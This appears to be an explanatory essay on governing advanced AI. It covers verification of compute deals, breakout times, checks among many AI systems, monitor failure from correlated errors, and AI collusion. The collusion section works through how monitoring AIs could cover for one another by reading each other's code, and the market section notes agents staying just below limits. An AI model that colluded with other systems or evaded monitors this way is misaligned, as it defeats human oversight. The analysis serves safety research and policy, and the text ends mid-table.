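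Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them what the plan calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but AIs have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. If somebody attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. The plan's rationale is that by then the main remaining dangers, including the collapse of the deal, would come from people.

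The handover is hard to reconcile with the plan's emphasis on reversibility, because an AI that can refuse a bad order from a president can also refuse an order to give its powers back. Each country or company would choose the values of its own AIs, and the AIs would bargain over their differences, so they might not form a single agency. But if they always acted together in deciding who could use force, they would have much of the power that Bostrom's definition gives a singleton.

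### How each side would check the other

Both plans begin with AI chips because the chips are expensive, specialised and hard to make. Only a few companies design them, and only a few factories can produce them. Auditors at those factories could record where every new chip goes.

Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Governments could combine sales records with mandatory reporting, intelligence work and data on electricity use. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. Many smuggled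 chips may be in large data centres that inspectors would easily find, but the estimates show that sales records alone can be badly wrong.

After finding the chips, inspectors would have to learn what the chips are being used for. A data centre that runs an existing model for customers is usually harmless under either plan, but one that secretly trains a new model could be very dangerous. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two technologies, already in some chips, that can help inspectors tell these uses apart. Attestation lets a chip prove that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and lets outsiders verify which program it is.

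These methods require both sides to trust the chip, and China has little reason to trust a chip from an American company. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that checks its digital components against one another, so neither side has to trust any single one. Devices called network taps copy the data entering and leaving the servers and send it to a separate group of computers, which both sides have secured. These computers repeat some of the work that the data centre's owner has declared. If the results don't match, the servers may have been doing something else. The inspectors receive only a report in an agreed format, so they don't learn the owner's secrets.

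In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya concludes that such taps are probably feasible. Taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to the initial cost. Chips inside the data centre exchange far more data, so inspectors would probably have to start gradually and check random samples.

| Method | What it could reveal | What exists now |
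|---|---|---|
| Tracking the chip supply | How many chips a country has | Sales records and export controls, which smugglers have evaded |
| Monitoring electricity use | Large undeclared data centres | Ordinary intelligence methods, which are weaker against small sites |
| Inspecting sites | Whether a data centre matches its owner's declaration | Voluntary reviews, such as METR's at Anthropic |
| Checks built into chips | Whether a chip is genuine and which program it runs | Attestation and confidential computing |
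| Network taps | Whether the servers did the declared work | Designs and plans for small demonstrations |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Legal protection that Kokotajlo wants to strengthen |

Using several methods makes cheating harder because a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, it would escape all three one time in eight. But the methods may not be independent, because a government that corrupted the official records might also intimidate the people who could contradict them.

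Alexander reports that the equipment Plan A needs would take one to two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at less than 10 billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on the subject where participants were still deciding how to build small demonstrations. A government that signed a deal tomorrow would have to rely mostly on human inspectors and intelligence agencies for the first year or two.

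### How long would a secret project need?

No inspection system will find every chip, but an agreement can tolerate some hidden ones if the breakout time is long enough for others to notice and respond. Breakout time is how long a cheating country would need to gain a dangerous lead. Plan A estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of each other's chips, and that a country training AI on the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

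Such a long time could follow from the way compute affects the speed of an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an explosion about five times as fast. The same rule implies that a project with a tenth of the compute would take about five times as long, and one with 1.5 per cent, or about one sixty-seventh, would take about 19 times as long. If the explosion would have taken one year with all American chips, it would take about 19 years with the hidden 1.5 per cent.

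China would need even longer. In the scenario, it has about a tenth as many chips as the United States before the deal, so hiding 1.5 per cent of them would give it about a tenth as many hidden chips. By the same rule, its secret project would take 94 years. The Chinese government therefore has more reason than the American government to worry about the other side's hidden chips.

These times assume that software stands still apart from the secret project's own work. Suppose instead that it also benefits from discoveries elsewhere, which multiply the efficiency of its chips by g every year. The breakout time is then:

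T = ln(1 + K × b) / b, where b = 0.7 × ln(g)

K is the time in years without outside progress, such as 19 or 94. The 0.7 comes from the fivefold rule, because 10^0.7 is about 5. The following figures are illustrative and are not the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency from outside | 1.5% of American chips | 1.5% of Chinese chips | 10% of Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
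| None | 19 years | 94 years | 25 years |
| 1.5 times | 6.5 years | 12 years | 7.4 years |
| 2 times | 4.8 years | 7.9 years | 5.3 years |
| 6.3 times | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |

In the last row, the required compute halves every 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace. At that pace, a Chinese project's breakout time falls from 94 years to less than four, and finding more of the chips makes little difference. A breakout time of more than a decade therefore depends on slowing software progress, or at least on keeping most of it away from secret projects.

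This is awkward for Plan A because publishing research would also help cheats. Plan A tries to limit the damage by getting most of its progress from larger training runs rather than new algorithms. Davidson adds that countries could favour algorithms that work only with a lot of compute, or design software that runs badly on the chips a secret project is likely to have. These measures would make the last row too pessimistic, since much of the recent progress might be useless to a small project.

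A secret project would also have to stay hidden for years and overtake the legal projects, which keep advancing until the mid-2030s. The scenario puts the chance of this below 10 per cent and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, because slowing the United States would be a benefit in itself. But China would also get that benefit by keeping the deal. Cheating would slightly raise its chance of winning, at the risk of losing everything the deal offered.

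In another discussion with the AI Futures Project, one participant feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. The participant wanted penalties for spreading such research, like those that already exist for some military technology. The project replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI. MIRI is more willing to accept that drawback. If a small group could make such a discovery, neither plan would be safe without some control over research. If the discovery needs large experiments, controls on compute would already prevent most of that work.

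### Davidson's objection: what if the deal collapses?

Projects with more compute would progress faster, so a race that began after a long slowdown could be very fast. Under Plan A, software progress nearly stops around 2030 while companies keep building data centres. Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal collapsed and a race began, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 and 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

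He compares the unused compute to dry tinder that people pile up while they hold back a fire. Unused algorithms would accumulate too, because companies would have to publish discoveries that the participating countries then judged too dangerous to use. Many more companies and countries could start an explosion, and each would fear that another might start one first.

The shortest of these times are doubtful. More chips can shorten a training run, but some experiments take time no matter how much compute a project has, and Ord's lower limit on generation time would also apply. Even so, an explosion that took a month would leave governments very little time to react.

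Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the rival. If either country broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's new compute without attacking its homeland. Both would then be roughly where they were before the deal.

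Davidson doubts that this would work. An intelligence explosion might be over before inspectors noticed it, and a cheating state could copy its new AI elsewhere just before losing its data centres. It might also have disabled the shut-off mechanism or sent troops to defend the sites. The arrangement becomes more complicated with more than two powers. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither could stop Europe alone.

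His main worry is that the victim would decide not to carry out the threat. Suppose the United States cheats. If China destroys the American data centres, it will lose its own as well. In the scenario, the United States has slightly less than twice as much compute as China by 2040. But both countries also keep their old chips in storage, and the United States has ten times as many of these. Mutual destruction would therefore leave China much further behind. Both countries would also have to lose their chip factories and robots, since the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by then chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. China would therefore have a good reason to join the race instead of carrying out the threat.

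This is the reverse of nuclear deterrence, because the victim's fear of retaliation would protect the cheat. China would carry out the threat only if it still believed that a fast explosion would probably end in an AI takeover. Davidson suggests making the threat more credible by letting highly reliable AIs destroy the data centres automatically, but a false alarm could ruin the world economy before any human could stop it.

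He also objects that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and algorithms. If the deal then failed, China might win and a single dictator might rule the world. The plan makes a singleton less likely while it lasts because nobody has a large lead. If it collapsed, though, the race would be close, and in Armstrong and colleagues' full-information model the leader takes the least care when rivals are close.

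Davidson is nonetheless sympathetic to Plan A, which he thinks would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese domination. He would start with the opposite approach, banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Countries could add chips later if they needed to, but persuading them to destroy valuable data centres would be very difficult. One contributor to Plan A proposed something similar and thought heavy restrictions on the supply of compute might gain 15 to 30 years by themselves.

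The disadvantage is that software spreads more easily than chips. Fewer data centres would make a collapse of the deal less dangerous, but continued software progress would shorten the breakout time of a hidden project, as the lower rows of the table show. Larger models that reason in readable language may also be easier to oversee than smaller ones whose internal reasoning is more efficient but unreadable. Davidson's approach looks better if the deal is likely to fail openly, but Plan A's looks better if secret cheating is the greater danger.

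### How long should a slowdown last?

MIRI would keep its halt in place until researchers can build superintelligence safely, however long that takes. Plan A calls such an open-ended halt unstable. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades but lapsed in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only 21 per cent of lasting thirty.

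Better technology also makes a long halt harder to enforce. Eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI, so inspectors would have to monitor far more people. So Alexander thinks the two countries should use the agreement to solve alignment within a decade or two.

Kokotajlo admits that even a decade might be too short if only humans did the research, but he expects human-level AIs to do most of it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a reply from Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks people working with such AIs would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop altogether.

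The choice depends mainly on whether imperfectly aligned AIs can do trustworthy alignment research. If they can, a halt would waste time while the agreement grew weaker. If they can't, Plan A would bring the world close to superintelligence with a false sense of safety. If the agreement collapsed, MIRI's halt would leave developers with less progress to build on than Plan A would, because it restricts research as well as training. But it lets companies keep making chips for existing models, so it too might build up a stock of chips that could speed up AI development after a collapse.

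### Costs and the power to enforce

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. People who think superintelligence is far away have no reason to accept the drawbacks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, finds the whole scenario implausible and describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those who don't.

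Plan A would sacrifice much less growth if its economic forecasts are right. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent in a year by 2032–33, and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Governments pay everyone a dividend from the new wealth. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the case for a slowdown doesn't depend on them. A country that expected much slower growth might still accept some delay to avoid losing control of AI. But delay is also dangerous, because advanced AI might help prevent pandemics or nuclear war. Alexander thinks that after some decades the dangers of delay would outweigh the benefit.

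Enforcement also gives governments new powers. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found the idea of American and Chinese officials monitoring all compute at least as frightening as superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course is more dangerous. A two-member Executive Council could decide which AI research the rest of the world may do, and interviews meant to uncover forbidden research could be used to intimidate scientists.

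Plan A reduces this danger by publishing research and leaving ordinary conversations with AI private. The public could then watch the regulators, and no government would need a secret project to know what others were doing. The plan protects less well against the United States and China acting together, since they would control most of the chip supply. Other countries would take part in the regulation, but as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

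*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* addresses a different complaint, that the plan settles too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error, and argues the exact opposite. The rising ceiling does give governments many occasions to change course, but the plan allows much less room for error in its last step, the handover to AIs.

### How close is an agreement?

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that Plan A's authors gave it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if the plan were adopted. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo has since revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, and discussed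 the reasons on a Lawfare podcast.

Some of the obstacles are political. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against American export controls on its chips, and he expects much greater resistance to destroying data centres. Another critic, whom Zvi quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres that they knew were targets. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and will see no need for a deal until they believe America and China are racing to superintelligence.

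AI companies have mixed incentives. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. An agreement would remove that excuse, but it would also limit the companies' most valuable product. Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of Plan A but praised its call for more transparency and wider access to AI. OpenAI would lose more than most companies if nearly all research were published, so support from one of its researchers doesn't show that the company would agree.

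Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so he expects that slowing the United States would slow China too. This conflicts somewhat with MIRI's warning that a Chinese company would catch up only six months into an American pause. Both could be right if Chinese developers caught up quickly by copying what Americans had already discovered and then advanced more slowly on their own. The United States would then lose its lead but might not fall far behind.

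Several of the steps he recommends would be useful without a treaty. The government could track chips, protect whistleblowers and require companies to use no more than, for example, 20 per cent of their compute for research and development and the rest to serve customers. Engineers could build and test the verification equipment so that a shortage of tools would not delay a deal once governments wanted one.

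A government convinced of the danger might take over its AI companies instead of seeking a deal. The same reader of the announcement thought this more likely, and the United States has legal powers and precedents for it. Two governments that each owned their country's frontier AI might find an agreement simpler to negotiate, but they would abandon Plan A's attempt to spread power among many companies.

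## Could many AI systems hold each other in check?

If many owners keep control of powerful AI, their systems might together stop any one of them from taking over. Turchin and colleagues described this as a net of AIs that police one another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has similarly argued that people are safe from a would-be supervillain because most people are good and can act together, and that many AIs could contain a few bad ones in the same way. His version depends on most AIs being good, an assumption that a more ambitious version tries to do without.

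### Rules instead of shared values

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists. It combines the knowledge of a vast number of people and institutions to solve problems none of them could solve alone. They can cooperate without agreeing on what is valuable, as when a shop serves customers whose religion its owner rejects. The chapter proposes bringing AI systems into the same arrangement. An AI could pursue any goal, however strange, if it got what it needed from others through trade rather than force or theft. People have disagreed about the right values since the beginnings of philosophy, and this arrangement would not require anyone to work them out for an all-powerful machine.

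An AI would have a reason to follow these rules while it was small. If it owned 1 per cent of the world's resources, it would depend on the owners of the other 99 per cent for most of what it wanted. If it robbed one of them, the rest could refuse to deal with it or join forces against it. An AI that owned 60 per cent would have much less reason to obey, because it could do without most of its trading partners and might defeat all of them together.

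One of the chapter's two models is seL4, a small operating-system core that lets each program use only the memory and devices it has explicit permission to use. Mathematical proofs show that programs cannot get around these limits, and according to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, autonomous systems running on seL4 withstood hackers in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The other model is the United States Constitution, which gives officials only the powers they need and sets institutions against one another. This makes government slower, but in the chapter's view, avoiding the worst outcomes is worth the delay.

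The argument depends on secure computers, because an AI that could break into other systems would have no need to trade with them. A small AI could also become a large one very quickly by taking over other people's machines. The seL4 kernel shows that very strong security is possible, but its proofs cover only a small core, and most software has nothing like them. AI may help. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects advanced models to write programs together with proofs that the programs work. The world would also need protection against physical force, for which the book proposes a system of many watchers who also watch one another.

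Even with perfect security, one agent might grow almost as large as all the others combined. The rules do little to prevent this, because a company could obey them all and still outgrow its competitors. The chapter suggests that specialists might keep their advantage because they are closest to the knowledge a particular job requires. It also cites Bitcoin, which became the system with the most computing power in the world by paying anyone who contributed. But Bitcoin's computers can do their simple calculations almost independently, whereas the chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly. An agent that far outgrew the others would also create the first-strike problem that MAIM is meant to manage.

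### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1988 that AI systems could control AI systems, much as institutions control institutions. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) developed this idea into comprehensive AI services, a full alternative to the usual picture of a single superintelligent agent. Each service does a limited job and then stops. A translation service, for example, might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate every kind of text well, but it would have no reason to make plans for the world.

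Drexler also separates using an AI from improving it. A translation system doesn't need to be able to rewrite itself, because other services can develop and test the next version. AI research can then accelerate as in the growth model, but the improvement happens across a whole industry rather than inside one machine. Since one of the services is developing new services, the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

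For large projects, several systems would propose competing plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, and other systems would each carry out a limited part of it or watch for problems. Drexler's later essay compares this to the Moon landing, which people achieved although no one person understood the whole project. An individual system might be untrustworthy, but its critics would have different training and information, and opposing tasks. Drexler thinks these differences would make it hard for the systems to collude in deceiving people.

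Drexler concludes that self-improving general agents "offer no compelling value", because services could do the same work more safely. This is one of his weaker claims. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* notes that he says little about when people would want agents. An investor might well prefer an agent they could tell to make money and then leave alone, since somebody would have to manage a set of services. Drexler himself expects people to build general agents unless somebody prevents it, and accepts that services would make such agents easier to build.

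Drexler's more important argument, which resembles Christiano's, is that if powerful services come first, a dangerous agent will appear in a world that already has equally capable defences. He distinguishes abilities that are enormous by present standards from what Bostrom called superpowers. An agent has a superpower only if its abilities in some area substantially exceed those of the rest of the world combined, so a superintelligent hacker among thousands of superintelligent security services would not have one. But this depends on the services being widely available, and Drexler warns that one group could get far ahead by using secret tools to accelerate its progress.

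### A general intelligence that nobody built

Drexler saw a network of services as a safer route to general intelligence. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, warns that such a network could itself become an AGI without anyone intending it, a possibility the paper calls patchwork AGI. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial report that it can't write alone. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then combines the results. With enough such agents, the network might be able to do almost any task, although no single agent could.

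The change could be gradual, or it could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better program for dividing up tasks. Either way, people might not notice. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network is never released, so there is no obvious point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and to look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

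They propose to make agents deal with one another in a controlled market with rules such as these:

| Rule | How it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and people approve important actions | There may be too many actions for people to check |
| Identity | Each agent has an unforgeable digital identity tied to a legal owner | Agents can copy themselves or create others, which makes them hard to track |
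| Reputation and deposits | Agents that break trust lose access to the market, along with money they deposited in advance | The AI that judges them may be open to manipulation |
| Fees | Agents pay for harm to others, such as filling a shared database with useless text | The harm may be hard to measure |
| Circuit breakers | The market slows or stops when activity rises dangerously fast | Agents may learn to stay just below the limit |
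| Limits on concentration | Overseers inspect or tax any group that gathers too much compute or power | A group may hide its size behind many owners |

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading during a crash. Circuit breakers in an AI market might start by charging one group of agents more for each transaction and, as a last resort, would pause everything except essential services. To stop agents from staying just below the limits that trigger these measures, Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the limits secret and change them over time.

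The market would be only one of four layers of defence, alongside safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation that includes liability and insurance. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes adding to the monitoring a public record, separate from the agents, of the rules that apply to them, their violations and the penalties they have received. Regulators could then check an agent's compliance without seeing its owner's code.

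This is still a design, and many of the measures don't yet exist in usable form. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer agents without them. Certificates might persuade customers to pay more for safety, but agents could still do business outside the market unless governments prevented it. Whoever runs the market could also misuse the power to suspend any agent in it. Tomašev and colleagues fear that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, might take over these controls and use them as weapons.

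### When can the weak stop the strong?

Rules restrain the strongest system only if the others can enforce them. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there are nine AI systems with different owners. The strongest has a strength of 20 and the other eight have 10 each, where strength stands for everything that would matter in a conflict, such as compute, money and weapons. A coalition can stop the strongest if

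k × W ≥ a × S

Here W is the coalition's combined strength and S is the strength of the system it opposes. The coordination factor, k, is the share of the coalition's strength left after delays, disputes and misunderstandings. The attack factor, a, is the amount of defensive strength needed to stop one unit of attacking strength. If attack and defence are equally easy, a is 1.

If the eight weaker systems lose a fifth of their strength through poor coordination, they still have 64 against the strongest system's 20. Even if five of them stayed out, the other three would have enough, with 24. But the coalition is much more vulnerable to members changing sides. If three of the eight joined the strongest system, that side would have 50, while the remaining five would have only 40 after coordination losses.

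The next table shows the largest share of total strength that one system could have and still be stopped by all the others together. The last two columns show how long a system that starts with 20 per cent would take to pass that share. In one column, its strength relative to the others' combined strength rises by a third each year, as it would if the system's strength doubled while theirs grew by half. In the other, its relative strength doubles each year.

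| Coordination and attack | Largest share the others can stop | Time if it gains a third a year | Time if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, a = 1 | 50% | 4.8 years | 2 years |
| k = 0.8, a = 1 | 44% | 4 years | 20 months |
| k = 0.5, a = 1 | 33% | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| k = 0.8, a = 2 | 29% | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| k = 0.5, a = 2 | 20% | none | none |
| k = 0.8, a = 0.5 | 62% | 6.5 years | 2.7 years |

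If the other systems coordinate perfectly and neither side has an advantage, a system must be stronger than all the others combined to escape their control. If attack is twice as easy as defence and the coalition wastes half its strength, a system with only a fifth of the total strength can escape. Having many competitors is therefore not enough to make a world safe.

Growth matters even more over time, because a leader that keeps growing faster than the others will eventually outgrow the whole coalition. The others have to act before then. If they needed six months to recognise the danger and agree on a response, the eight months in the fourth row would leave them only two months to spare. If the returns to research effort are above 1, the leader may gain faster each year, which would shorten all these times. Sharing discoveries, as Plan A requires, would lengthen them by helping the others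 keep up.

Each member of a coalition might also prefer to let the others take the risk of fighting. Small states have often faced this problem when a neighbour grew too strong. AI systems might make commitments that other systems can check by reading their code. This would help a coalition stay together, but the strongest system could use the same method to make reliable promises to its allies.

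Drexler mainly proposes making attacks harder before any dangerous agent exists. Superintelligent services would first simulate attacks and defences under conditions that favour the attacker. People would then build defences with a large margin of safety, watch for physical threats and keep enough force ready to stop them. If these measures reduced *a* from 2 to 0.5, the largest share the others could stop would rise from 29 to 62 per cent. But someone would have to pay for the defences and build them in time, and the defences might require strict limits on the physical resources that untrusted agents can own.

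The example treats strength as a single number, but one system might have an ability that all the others lack, such as a way into the others' computers. It also leaves out nuclear deterrence.

### Does scale favour one general system?

A balance is easier to keep if AI remains a business with many competitors. In 2019 it seemed plausible that developers would build a separate system for each job. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services) objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Drexler accepted part of this criticism when he looked back at his report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought his general picture fitted reality "quite well", but language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected.

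Foundation models give large developers an advantage because training a model costs the same however many uses it has. A company that spends $1 billion on a model and uses it for 1,000 services spends $1 million per service. A competitor that offers only one service would have to spend the whole billion on it, build a much smaller model or rent the large company's model. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* raises the possibility that only a few companies will be able to afford the largest models.

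Tomašev and colleagues think cost will also preserve variety. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This is a convincing reason to expect many kinds of agent, but those agents may still be versions of a few large models. They also expected a patchwork partly because individual models had uneven abilities, and in 2025 most could not complete software tasks that took a person three hours. That reason is now weaker, because models often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a model still gains something from a network, but customers need fewer specialist agents to cover its weaknesses.

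Some technologies might help smaller developers. Efficient models could run on ordinary devices, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computers to work on data without decrypting it, could let organisations train a model together without revealing their data or the model to one another. For now, this encryption requires too much computation for large models. The most likely result is a market where many services use models from a few suppliers. A supplier doesn't automatically control its customers' agents, but it could change or withdraw the model they all rely on.

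### Can a network act as one agent?

Drexler argues that a group of AI systems is not a single agent just because its members are intelligent. Even if each member consistently pursues its own goal, the group may have no common goal. An outsider can also ask one member to check another's work, which is impossible with a single agent. A system that cannot learn or remember between tasks also cannot negotiate with others over time.

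These points show that a network doesn't have to act as one agent, but it still might. Tomašev and colleagues compare networks of AI agents to companies. A company's employees want different things and often compete, but the company can still make plans, sign contracts and pursue aims that few of them share. AI agents could form such groups more easily than people do, because they can exchange information very quickly, many may be copies of the same model, and a single coordinator might be able to deal with every member without layers of managers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that colluding AI systems could acquire new abilities or goals as a group. Drexler also takes seriously the risk that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident.

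The number of agents matters less than how they behave, as with copies of a single model. Agents that bid against one another for work are separate parties, but if they all follow one coordinator that can replace any of them, they are closer to a single agent. Competing agents could come under such a coordinator without changing themselves, because customers may find it convenient to use one.

In the coalition example, such a change would have the same effect as members switching sides. If the strongest system became the coordinator for three of its eight rivals, the balance could disappear without a conflict, a merger or a change in ownership.

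### Are systems built on the same model independent?

AI systems can check one another only if they don't all miss the same problems. Suppose five AI monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only one attack in 100,000. But if half of each monitor's mistakes come from a blind spot they all share, all five will miss about one attack in 20, and adding another hundred monitors with the same blind spot would hardly help.

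*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

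Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications. Each company used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have been rejected by every one of 20 companies. In the simulation, about 20 per cent were. Some of this agreement may have been justified, because some applicants were less suitable. But the result shows that a large number of similar judges can provide little protection.

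*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. This is a serious problem because people will rely on AI oversight most when models are too capable for people to check. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different basic design may not reverse it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, made in forecasting 568 questions. It suggests that the models share much of their training data, learn from similar human feedback and have related designs. These correlations are less alarming than they look, because forecasters who share no flaws will often be surprised by the same events. For example, if two forecasters both correctly give a fair coin a 50 per cent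 chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Models may give the same wrong answers because some questions are hard, not because the models share a flaw. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less than expected. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

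But their second experiment shows that this method can hide a shared flaw. They had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so if every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues compared only OpenAI's models with one another, the models seemed almost independent. As they added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models showed. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right.

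An attack that every monitor misses will succeed, whether the monitors share a flaw or the attack is just very hard to detect. Fixing a shared flaw requires different monitors, while catching an attack that is hard to detect requires better ones. These experiments measure unintentional mistakes on test questions, so they don't show whether models would share a dangerous goal, although copies of one model probably would.

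A shared model could also undermine the coalition in the earlier example. Suppose six of the eight weaker systems run on the same foundation model, and the strongest system finds a flaw that lets it disable them. The remaining two would have a combined strength of 16 after coordination losses, too little to stop a system with a strength of 20. If the flaw let the strongest system control its rivals rather than disable them, taking over three would be enough to break the coalition. Limits on concentration would therefore have to cover the companies that supply the models as well as the owners of the agents.

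## Would AI systems side with humans or with each other?

AI systems that monitor one another might also deliberately cover for one another. This would be a form of collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against the interests of the people they should serve. Collusion could defeat both a self-policing net of AIs and the cross-monitoring in Plan A, because the monitors would be on the same side as the systems they monitor.

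Copies of one model are the most likely to collude. They have the same goals, so if one copy wants to escape human control, a copy assigned to monitor it probably does too. They hardly need to negotiate, since each can predict what the other will do by asking what it would do itself. Models from different companies have less in common, but their similar training might give them similar goals. Even AIs with different goals could help one another if they could prove that they would keep their promises, which they might be able to do by sharing their code. Human conspirators can't offer that kind of proof, so each has to worry that the other will confess first.

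### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two AIs have both misbehaved, and each has the job of reporting the other. If both keep quiet, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. If both report, each gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping quiet, so the overseers want the AIs to defect. Standard game theory predicts that both will report.

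The prediction can fail if each player is a program that reads the other's code before acting, a setting studied in open-source game theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the simplest such player, CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one designer switched to a program that always defects, the other's CliqueBot would detect the difference and defect too, so the designer who switched would get 0 instead of the 3 for defecting against a cooperator. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither designer can gain by changing only their own program.

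CliqueBot is fragile, since one altered character is enough to end the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Christiano and Yudkowsky co-wrote, showed that programs can also cooperate without being copies, by proving facts about each other's behaviour. Its programs had unlimited time to think. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. One of them, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With the payoffs above and a long enough search, the program in each row gets the following:

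| | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
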